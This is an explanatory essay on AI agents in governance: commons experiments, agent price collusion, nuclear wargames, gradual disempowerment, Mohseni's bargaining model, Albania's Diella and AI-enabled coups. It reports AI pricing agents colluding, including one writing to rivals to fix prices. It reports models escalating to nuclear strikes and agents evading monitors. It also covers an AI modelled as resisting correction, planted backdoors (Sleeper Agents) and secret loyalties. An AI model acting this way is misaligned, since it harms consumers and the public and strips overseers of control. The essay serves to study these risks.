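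Most of the models in the 2024 tests emptied the lake of fish, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Communication helped, which is consistent with Elinor Ostrom's research on villages. So did a prompt that made each agent consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as it planned to. This suggests that some failures came from poor foresight rather than greed, since maximizing an agent's own catch over a year should also have required holding back.

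Later work gives reason to doubt that better reasoning would solve the problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had agents choose whether to contribute to a fund that benefited everyone, including those who paid nothing. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less than some ordinary models. Better reasoning may help a model predict that overfishing will use up the fish, but may also lead it to calculate that it gains more by letting the others pay. The two games differ, though, because overfishing soon hurts the agent that does it, while an agent that doesn't contribute to the fund gains as long as the others keep paying.

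GovSim's agents know how fast the fish grow back and can see afterwards who caught what. A real fisheries agency has to estimate the stock, and some boats lie about their catch. A government also has inspectors and can close the lake to fishing, so the experiment is a better guide to how agents might treat an unmanaged resource than to how they would behave when fishing under a licence.

### Sellers that keep prices high

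Cooperation helps the fishing agents, but cooperation between sellers can hurt customers. Huang and colleagues had three AI sellers offer the same product, which cost each of them 10 to supply. The cheapest seller won the sale in each of ten rounds, so competition should have pushed the price down towards 10. The sellers could send each other messages, but no prompt mentioned fixing prices.

A run counted as collusion if prices climbed over the ten rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient personality. With so few runs, chance could explain the differences between the prompts. Still, the four cases of collusion show that AI sellers can arrive at high prices without being told to.

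AI agents can also collude without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 soon charged more than the competitive price, and that apparently harmless phrases in the prompt affected how much more. A competition authority would find this hard to prosecute because it usually looks for an agreement, and there may be none.

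*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, went further by writing to its competitors to propose common prices, and they raised theirs. The prompt had told the agents to do whatever it took to have the most money after a year, which an agent may have taken as permission to coordinate prices. But a firm that cared about profit could easily write a similar prompt if it didn't consult lawyers.

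This matters for cities that want AI agents to buy from private suppliers' agents. A procurement agent could choose the lowest of five bids every time and still pay too much if the bidders' agents had settled on a high price. To avoid this, it would need an estimate of what the product costs to make, or a bid from a supplier outside the group.

### Simulated towns

Experiments with whole towns look more like government, but so far they are weaker evidence. The best-known early example, *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), put 25 agents in a small virtual town, where they made friends and spread the word about a Valentine's Day party. None of the agents lacked food or money, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave under scarcity.

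*Project Sid*, by the company Altera (2024), studied taxation and voting among agents in the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, a constitution required the agents to put about a fifth of their goods into a common chest, and they mostly did. After some of them campaigned against the tax, the agents voted for a lower rate and then paid less. This shows that language models can follow a rule, argue about it and follow the new version. The experiment provides little evidence of whether they would pay if they were short of food or if somebody could steal from the chest.

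Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made AI agents struggle to survive in *Artificial Leviathan*. The agents needed food and could farm, trade or rob one another. At first they robbed each other often. Gradually, the losers of fights accepted the winners' protection, until one agent ruled them all and most of the robbery stopped. This matches the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people would submit to a ruler to escape a war of all against all.

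The match with Hobbes's theory is less surprising given that the researchers designed the game around that theory and gave the agents the option of submitting. Hobbes's argument was also almost certainly in the models' training data, and the models may have reproduced it. Even if the result is sound, it is not encouraging for the residents of a town governed this way, since peace came from obedience to whoever won the most fights, and the agents had no way to vote the winner out.

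### Models as rival states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models might conduct foreign policy. In each run, eight agents based on the same model each led an invented country. Every turn, they chose from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tried five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and often began to build up their armed forces. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which no sensible government would use.

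In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In about 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. The models sometimes became less violent, but none ever gave in.

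Threats in these games led to counter-threats more often than to concessions, and crises grew faster when both sides treated each other as credible. This counts against the hope that AI-run states could avoid war by making their promises and threats more believable. A believable threat helps avoid war only if the other side backs down, and these models more often escalated.

The rules of the game changed the results considerably. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A model that passes a test without deadlines might therefore behave very differently in a real crisis, where leaders often have only hours to respond.

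A simulated nuclear strike kills nobody, and the models may have treated the exercise as a story in which the crisis should build to a climax. Human players also take risks in war games that they would not take in office. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts made broadly similar choices but differed significantly in the details, and the models' choices depended on how the researchers set up the simulation. Payne's 95 percent therefore does not measure the chance of nuclear war between AI-run states. It is still a good reason not to let these models decide alone about weapons, because nobody yet knows how much of their behaviour in a game would carry over to real decisions.

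### From the laboratory to a city

A city that wants to use these results has to check how closely its own agents resemble those in the experiments. It could start with the prompts, because a sentence about optimism or patience could change the result more than switching models did. Whoever writes a city's prompts therefore influences how it shares its electricity, even if they only mean to set a tone. A city could treat such prompts like regulations and test each change before using it.

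The age of the models is harder to allow for. GPT-2, one of the models in Johnson's experiment, dates from 2019, and companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in these tests. Newer models should make fewer mistakes about how fast fish stocks recover, but they can also be better at organising a price cartel. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in contained simulations, in some of which agents competed with another process for computing power. It found that a model's capability alone did not explain how often it pursued a harmful goal and evaded the monitor. A city therefore cannot assume that the next version of its software will compete more or less fairly than the current one.

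Penalties also work better with some models than with others. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes let agents give away some of their resources, and the recipient got twice the amount given. All the agents did well if they all gave, but each could keep more for itself by giving less. When agents could spend resources to punish those that gave too little, groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet used punishment to increase their resources, but groups based on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit.

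In that game, agents had to decide whether to punish each other. A city would not need to rely on agents to do this, because it could meter their use and cut off any agent that exceeded its quota. None of these experiments tested an outside authority with that power, so they are a poor guide to how agents would behave in a well-run city, though they are more useful for places without such an authority. Hard limits would probably prevent most overloads, but agents might hide their use or trade quotas with an ally, as A and C traded places in the queue.

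A city could test this fairly cheaply by running its agents on a copy of its system, simulating an afternoon when every department has a deadline, and comparing the results with and without quotas. It would also need to check which departments waited longest, because a system can avoid every overload and still leave one department with nothing.

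## Would a state that no longer needs its people still serve them?

A city can meter its AI agents and cut off any that use too much power, but residents benefit only if the government sets the quotas with their interests in mind. Governments now have practical reasons to do so, because they get most of their money from taxes on people's wages and spending, and they need people to staff their offices and armies. If AI systems brought in the money and did the work of officials and soldiers, a government could lose those reasons without anyone seizing power.

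*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence their governments by voting and protesting, but also because the state needs them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because they benefit from it, and that AI will remove that incentive.

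### Taxes, work and soldiers

Suppose a state can spend 10,000 euros on a girl's schooling and expects her to pay 15,000 euros more in taxes as an adult because of it. A treasurer who cared only about revenue would still fund the school. If AI later does most of the work, and the schooling adds only 2,000 euros to her taxes, the state loses 8,000 euros on each pupil. Drago and Laine use schools to answer people who expect some jobs to stay human. Parents may well still want human teachers, but those jobs will last only if someone pays for them.

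As a warning sign, Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. A government that relied as heavily on a few AI companies would have much less to gain from a skilled population.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the security forces restrain a government. A ruler who mistreats his soldiers' families risks a coup, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Using drones in place of police officers would weaken this restraint, and software that predicts protests could help the police stop them before they start. A state that no longer needed its people's taxes would then not have to fear their revolt either.

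States would automate partly because their rivals do. In a worst case that Carvalho considers unlikely, a country's elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once production and military power no longer depended on its population, and they might dismantle public education. He also notes that industrial countries built welfare states to stave off revolution, so whether states keep serving their people may depend largely on whether those people could still revolt.

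### Services and political rights

These writers predict that public services will get worse and that people will lose their say in how the state treats them. The two predictions need separate tests, because residents could have an excellent hospital but no way to dismiss the people in charge of it. In the milder of two futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls and services improve. Elections continue but decide less, because politicians rely on AI systems to draft the laws and explain them.

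A ruler also has different reasons to withhold public services and political rights. Services cost money, which a state rich from AI might have plenty of. Free elections are cheap, but he could lose one. AI wealth may therefore threaten political rights sooner than services, provided the ruler still has some reason to spend money on people.

### A bargain between people and AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to work out when such a reason would remain. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, the human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take the AI's place in the bargain, so the model can also describe a ruler and his subjects.

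| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | People's share of the resources; the AI gets 1 − *x* | To be agreed |
| *s* | How productive resources are in people's hands | 1 before AI, 3 with it |
| *x*ₕ | The share that leaves people as well off as before AI | 1/3 |
| *x̄* | The share that keeps human labour and institutions working | 0.05 |
| *κ* | The AI's output per unit of resources | Any |
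| *θ* | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity it would keep without people | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| *α* | The AI's care: the weight it puts on people's welfare, from 0 to 1 | 0 at first |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| *δ* | The fraction of their old welfare that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
| *γ* | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output | 0 at first |

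People's welfare is *u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are in their hands. Each extra unit of resources helps them less than the one before. Before AI, they have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. Once AI triples *s*, a third of the resources gives them the same welfare.

The AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*) as long as people get at least *x̄*. If they get less, it produces only *θκ*(1 − *x*), which equals *θκ* when they get nothing. Its payoff is (1 − *α*) × its output + *α* × people's welfare. "Care" here refers only to how the AI acts, not what it feels.

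An AI with no care (*α* = 0) pays people only for their help. It gains from a deal if *κ*(1 − *x*) is more than *θκ*, so *x* has to be less than 1 − *θ*. The AI's capability, *κ*, doesn't affect this limit because it raises the AI's output by the same factor with and without people. People gain only if *x* is more than *x*ₕ. Both sides can therefore gain only while 1 − *θ* is larger than both *x*ₕ and *x̄*. In the example, no deal can benefit both sides once the AI would keep two thirds of its productivity without people.

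Even when such a deal is possible, people may not get it. If *p* is close to 1, the AI offers just enough to keep people working or to match what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is more. In the example, people would lose half their old welfare if bargaining failed, so they might have to accept the remaining half, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

### Why competing AI systems would bid, and then stop

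People would do better if several AI systems competed for their help, much as residents do when cities compete for them. Suppose two AI systems bid, people can work with only one, and *θ* is 0.5. The winner produces *κ*(1 − *x*) and the loser produces 0.5*κ*. If the first offers people 20 percent of the resources, the second gains by offering 25 percent, and the bids rise until they reach 50 percent. At that point the winner produces no more than the loser, and people receive the full value of their help.

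In general, the bidding stops at 1 − *θ*, because competition can raise the price of people's help to its full value but cannot increase that value. At *θ* = 0.9, people can get at most 10 percent, however many AI systems bid, and at *θ* = 1 they get nothing. People may also have to compete with one another. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have without a deal.

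Once *θ* is 1, people can still rely on their ability to do damage or on the AI's care. For the first to be enough in the example, *γ* would have to be more than 1/3, so a breakdown would have to cost the AI over a third of its output. The second depends on a comparison. A caring AI gives people another unit of resources only if it values their gain in welfare more than the output it gives up. Call people's gain from an extra unit, when they have exactly *x*ₕ, *u*′. It is about 1.1 in the example. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people end up better off than before AI only if

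*α* > *κ* / (*κ* + *u*′).

The AI needs an *α* of about 0.48 if *κ* is 1, 0.90 if *κ* is 10, and 0.999 if *κ* is 1,000. These numbers depend on the units used to measure output and welfare, so only the trend towards 1 means much.

### One less caring AI

Several AI systems that care about people would not necessarily protect them better than one. Each system benefits when people are better off, whichever system provides the help, so each has a reason to leave the helping to the others. In equilibrium, a system gives no resources until every system that cares more has given all it can.

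Suppose two AI systems start with 50 units of resources each. Together they earn 10 units a round, which they divide in proportion to what they own. The first cares enough about people to give them 4 units a round whenever it can. The second cares less and gives nothing while people have more than *x*ₕ. In the first round, each AI earns 5 units. The first keeps 1 and the second keeps all 5, so the second earns more in the next round. By the seventh round, the first AI earns less than 4 units. People need a third of all income, and by the eleventh round the first AI's whole income, about 3.3 units, is slightly less than that.

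Mohseni proves a general version of this result. If AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep, and at least one AI with any resources has an *α* no higher than *κ* / (*κ* + *u*′), people's share falls to *x*ₕ or below in a finite time. This is selection pressure again, because an AI that uses resources to care for people grows more slowly.

Penalties can stop uncaring systems from spreading. In a related model, caring systems leave people a third of the resources and uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate half of their resources, the expected loss is 25 percent. That is less than the third that caring systems give up, so uncaring systems still spread. If the monitors catch 80 percent, the expected loss is 40 percent, and uncaring systems die out while they are still rare. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch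 fewer uncaring systems as more of the monitors become uncaring themselves.

### What the model assumes

The model shows what would follow if AI stopped needing people, but it doesn't show that this will happen. Mohseni assumes that *θ* rises with capability, though he acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing. He also assumes that *p* and *δ* rise and *γ* falls. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment generally also assume that AI progress continues without interruption.

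The claim that an AI must care almost perfectly about people assumes what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that as an AI becomes more capable, it gets ever more value from an extra unit of resources than people would. A system that only had to run a city's buses would soon have enough electricity. The required level of care also stays below 1 if people become more productive with resources as fast as the AI becomes more capable.

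The model also depends on *δ* being above zero, which means that people lose something if bargaining fails. An AI that needed nothing people had could leave them alone, and they would be no worse off than before AI. Mohseni replies that the AI could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. That is plausible in a free market, but a government could reserve land and energy for people. The model doesn't estimate how likely a government is to do this, which is its weak point as a forecast.

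### What oil did to democracy

States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments can be rich without taxing people much. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for farm products.

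Ross found some support for three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may reduce the demand for democracy, oil money can pay for larger security forces, and oil-based growth may not create the educated, specialised workforce that often demands a say. These explanations match the argument about AI quite well. The first also suggests that a government may improve services to avoid granting rights.

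But countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, and some might have been dictatorships even without it. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using data that in some cases went back to the 19th century. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many of their tests suggested that these resources helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites similar evidence from Latin America, where dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

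Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, an average over a long historical period hides the effect. Likewise, AI income would make a government independent of its taxpayers only if the government collected it.

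The dispute isn't settled, but oil seems more likely to keep existing rulers in power than to turn democracies into dictatorships. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013), a review of later research, Ross concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* found that non-tax revenue made democracies more stable too.

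### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Autocrats ruled both countries throughout 1995 to 2014, when each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

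| State | Public services | Political rights |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Very good | Strong before and after the discovery of oil |
| Oman | Much better since the 1970s | Weak |
| Equatorial Guinea | Poor | Weak |

Oman is strong evidence that a state with its own income need not neglect its people, though it offers no reassurance about their political rights. Eibl and Hertog think Gulf rulers spent generously because they faced credible threats of revolt. If so, Oman's hospitals depended partly on a threat that AI might remove. Drago and Laine also point out that a ruler who has bought people's consent can later return to repression.

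The Gulf also shows that a state can need people's work without granting them political rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the UAE's population and do most of the work in its private sector, but they cannot vote and have very little say in government. They can leave if wages are too low, which gives employers a reason to pay them.

Oil differs from AI in ways that could make AI more dangerous. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers and officials, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out or loses its value. AI could replace those workers and would not run out. But oil was often discovered in countries that had never been democracies, whereas some leading AI companies are in countries where people can already vote.

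### Votes that outlast taxes

Norway is the best case for relying on existing institutions. It was already a stable democracy with a competent, fairly honest civil service when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly high levels of democracy did not.

Pensioners also show that democracies serve people whose work they do not need. Few pensioners have jobs and none serve in the army, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Pensioners vote, and younger voters have reason to support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

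Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that working people still fund and staff the state that pays the pensions. If everyone were in the pensioners' position, votes would have to protect people without help from strikes, tax revolts or disobedient soldiers. A government that ignored an election result would then risk much less. This is a serious worry, but it concerns a government already willing to break the constitution. Before a government reaches that point, voters can still pass laws that make breaking the constitution harder, for example by requiring a minimum number of human soldiers under separate commands.

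Mohseni's model also gives a reason to act early. People who can still halt the development of more independent AI can demand promises in return for letting it continue. Later, they would be bargaining with a stronger party, which is the commitment problem Fearon described between states. Even if those promises became law, they would preserve people's position only if they were enforced by someone the stronger party could not replace.

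### A public share of AI income

A government could tax AI profits or buy shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. Norway's oil fund, worth more than $1.7 trillion (over $300,000 per resident), shows that a state can save a windfall for its people.

A public dividend would address the fear of poverty better than the fear of powerlessness. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government now depends on its taxpayers, but people who live on the dividend would depend on the government. An official could punish a critic by stopping her payments.

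If each resident owned shares personally, the government would find it harder to single her out, because it would have to take her property. But she could lose influence by selling her shares or by owning the wrong companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to industrialists. A fund that kept buying into new companies would partly avoid this problem.

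Competition limits both plans. Drago and Laine expect that a state that taxes AI heavily to fund a basic income would fall behind states that don't. They would rather put AI in ordinary people's hands so that people's work keeps some value. This would preserve their income and bargaining power, but only while a person with AI can do something that AI alone can't do more cheaply.

### Officials with a conscience

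Many officials treat people decently because they think it is right. Drago and Laine grant that culture and institutions are powerful and slow to change, but expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run. In Mohseni's model, this decency is the *α* of the people who control the AI. If AI makes basic services cheap, *α* needn't be especially high for them to fund those services.

A ruler's goodwill is a less reliable protection for rights. A generous ruler may have a selfish successor, and a ruler who is sure of his own good intentions may see no need for an opposition. Officials' values restrain a government best when many officials have to cooperate before it can harm anyone. Automation reduces that number, so a government that wants to keep the restraint should be slowest to automate the jobs where an official's refusal matters most, such as policing protests and counting votes.

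### AI systems built to care

Developers might build care for people into AI systems. A police system that refused to attack peaceful protesters would replace some of the protection that soldiers' consciences now provide. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough if each system merely follows its owner's wishes. For example, an AI tax auditor could keep following the ministry's instructions after the ministry had stopped serving the public.

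An AI trained to care about people might instead learn to care about a measure of their welfare, such as income or reported satisfaction. Mohseni uses *ψ*, which ranges from 0 to 1, to represent how closely the measure follows real welfare. An AI with care *α* then acts as if its care were *αψ* / (1 − *α* + *αψ*). If *α* is 0.9 and *ψ* is 0.5, its effective care is about 0.82.

People may also want the power to correct the AI, which it may refuse to grant even if it is willing to feed them. In another version of the model, this can happen even though the AI's goal is limited. Let *c* be the weight people put on control compared with consumption, *ρ* the chance that they use full control to correct the AI, and *g* the value the AI puts on its goal. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people can be better off than before AI only if *α* is at least *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*). If *g* is 0.5 and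 *c* is 0.2, *α* must be at least 0.2 when the chance of correction is 10 percent, and at least about 0.67 when it is 80 percent. An AI with an *α* of 0.5 would therefore accept oversight at the 10 percent level but resist it at 80 percent.

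## Who would control a governing AI

Even if a governing AI accepted human oversight, someone would have to oversee it, and the person with the legal right to direct it may not be the one who can change what it does.

Someone has to set the system's goals, choose the data it receives, and give it access to files and payment systems. Someone also has to install updates, which can change how it handles the same file, and be able to switch it off. Different people can hold each of these powers. In a housing office, a minister might tell the software to put disabled applicants first. But the government's IT agency decides whether the software receives their medical reports, and the company that supplies the model may be able to replace it overnight.

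Albania's AI "minister", Diella, has had little power so far, but the country's opposition, courts and prosecutors have already had to deal with several of these means of control.

### How a chatbot became a minister

Diella went online on 19 January 2025 as an assistant on the government portal e-Albania. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs the portal and developed the assistant. According to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, Diella had recorded 972,000 interactions by September, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

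On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet who would oversee all public procurement, as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported. Two presidential decrees over the next few days made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A week after the announcement, the avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave up his speaking time for this because the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

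At a conference in Berlin that October, Rama joked that Diella "is very loyal to her father", according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Unlike Diella, even a loyal human minister can resign or testify against the prime minister.

### The actor's lawsuit

The avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Bisha signed a contract with the government in December 2024. By her account, it allowed the government to use her face and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year. She learned of the avatar's new role when she watched the cabinet presentation at home with her family.

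Bisha is suing the government, AKSHI, Rama and a company that helped produce the avatar. She wants them to stop using her image and voice and to pay €1 million in damages. The government says her claim has no basis. A law professor told Shehu that the case depends on data protection, since Albanian law treats a face and a voice as personal data and forbids their use beyond the agreed purpose. The court scheduled a hearing for 23 February 2026 on whether to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules. No final judgment has been reported.

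If Bisha wins, the government may have to take the avatar down, but it could keep the software and give it another face.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the appointment, asking the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a basis in law. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports that they also believe only real people may hold government office, because an algorithm cannot answer to citizens.

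The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, mainly on procedural grounds. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court found no general rule in the decrees that it could review, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. They describe Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and helps to process procurement data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*. The decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges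 would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

The court also set out principles for any use of AI in government. Software cannot create or extend a public power, or take one over from the official who holds it. Its use needs a clear basis in law, and officials must be able to suspend it if someone may have manipulated its data. The legally responsible official remains responsible and cannot blame the technology. The ruling therefore leaves Rama answerable for what Diella does, but it neither bans the system nor approves of AI ministers.

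### What Diella has decided

No public evidence shows that Diella has decided a single tender. An IT expert told Shehu that nobody outside the government knows whether it has become more than a chatbot. Rama has said that the government uses Diella to process data quickly and does not leave final decisions to it, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. The government promises that auditors will be able to check Diella's decisions, but it has not fully explained how the system will oversee tenders. Diella still won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai in February 2026, against more than 1,500 other submissions.

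| Lever | Who appears to hold it for Diella |
|---|---|
| Goals | The prime minister, under the presidential decrees |
| Data | AKSHI, which manages the state's databases |
| Access | AKSHI, which also runs the government's IT systems |
| Updates | AKSHI for the assistant, Microsoft and OpenAI for the technology underneath |
| Off switch | The prime minister and AKSHI, and probably the suppliers |

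Some of this is inference, because the government has published so little about the system. Watson's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin «Diella» muss vor Gericht* reports that critics cannot inspect its source code. But AKSHI answers directly to Prime Minister Rama, so he can probably influence every part of the system that the suppliers don't control.

### The investigation of AKSHI

By September 2026, a year after Diella became "minister", AKSHI was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, the Spanish news agency EFE reported in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

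Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had moved against eight people the previous December, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, who were put under house arrest. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the prosecutors have examined 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total. They allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices, and that members of the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that officials allegedly took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes.

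These are still allegations. Prosecutors had charged several people by August 2026 but had not indicted anyone, and there have been no reports of a trial since. One court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court overturned part of the seizure. The former director has left house arrest and must now report to the prosecutors regularly, as Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* describes.

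The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and prosecutors do not accuse the software of anything. A story that the AI minister itself stole money came from a Croatian satirical website. The speaker of Russia's lower house repeated it as fact at a meeting Vladimir Putin attended, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026).

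### How an agency could rig an honest system

The case matters because an agency that controls an AI's data can get the result it wants even when the software works correctly. It will not show that Diella favoured anyone, even if prosecutors prove every allegation.

Suppose three firms offer to build a government database for €4 million, €4.4 million and €5 million, and officials want the most expensive firm to win. They require every bidder to have completed three government databases in the past two years, which only that firm has done. The software rejects the two cheaper bids, and the state pays €1 million more than it needed to. An auditor who read the software's log would see that it had applied every rule correctly. Prosecutors suspect something similar at AKSHI. Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that officials there allegedly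 favoured companies by setting unlawful criteria.

Programmers could also tamper with the software itself, for example by making it give top marks to any bid that contains a certain odd phrase. If three of 100,000 bids contained the phrase, an auditor who tested 500 bids at random would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of finding one.

Such behaviour can be hard to remove even for people who know it is there. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it, so their experiment is not evidence that any government's software contains something like it.

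### Officials who can refuse

A head of government can usually set an AI's goals and choose the people who run it, so he could misuse it without giving an obviously illegal order. For example, he might have the tax authority's software prioritize audits of prominent people. Each audit of a newspaper owner might be lawful, and only someone who compared all the audits would see the pattern. If he gave human inspectors the same instruction, one of them might tell a journalist.

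In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make it easier for a leader to seize power illegally. Such a leader needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and he may never try if he expects some of them to refuse. If AI systems did their work and obeyed him, he would need only a few accomplices.

South Korea shows how this check can work. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers and officers carried out their orders slowly or not at all, and enough legislators got into the building to vote against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it attributed the quick end of martial law partly to citizens' resistance and the reluctance of soldiers and police.

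Replacing many people with copies of one AI model could make a coup easier, even if the model were as likely to refuse as each person. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Twenty copies of one model with the same chance of refusing would probably all respond the same way, so the chance that all obey would be close to 90 percent. In practice, officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and some coups could survive a few refusals.

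A developer could build AI systems with a secret loyalty to the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from Davidson and his co-authors that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce. Plotters could also come from outside the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive with unrestricted access to an unreleased AI system shares it with a few trusted researchers and begins using it to gain power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions hidden backdoors, instructions from insiders and cyberattacks as ways plotters could take control of an automated army.

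No army can yet operate without people, so all this is a forecast. Human soldiers are also an unreliable check, since many coups have succeeded with their help. But the argument only requires that soldiers' refusals sometimes stop a coup or deter a leader from attempting one, and the South Korean case makes this plausible.

### Who defines "unlawful"

One reply is that developers could build AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents should obey the law even when their owners tell them to break it. In the example with 20 officers, having similar copies would then protect the public, because they would all refuse. An AI also has no family for the plotters to threaten, so it might be a better check than a frightened officer.

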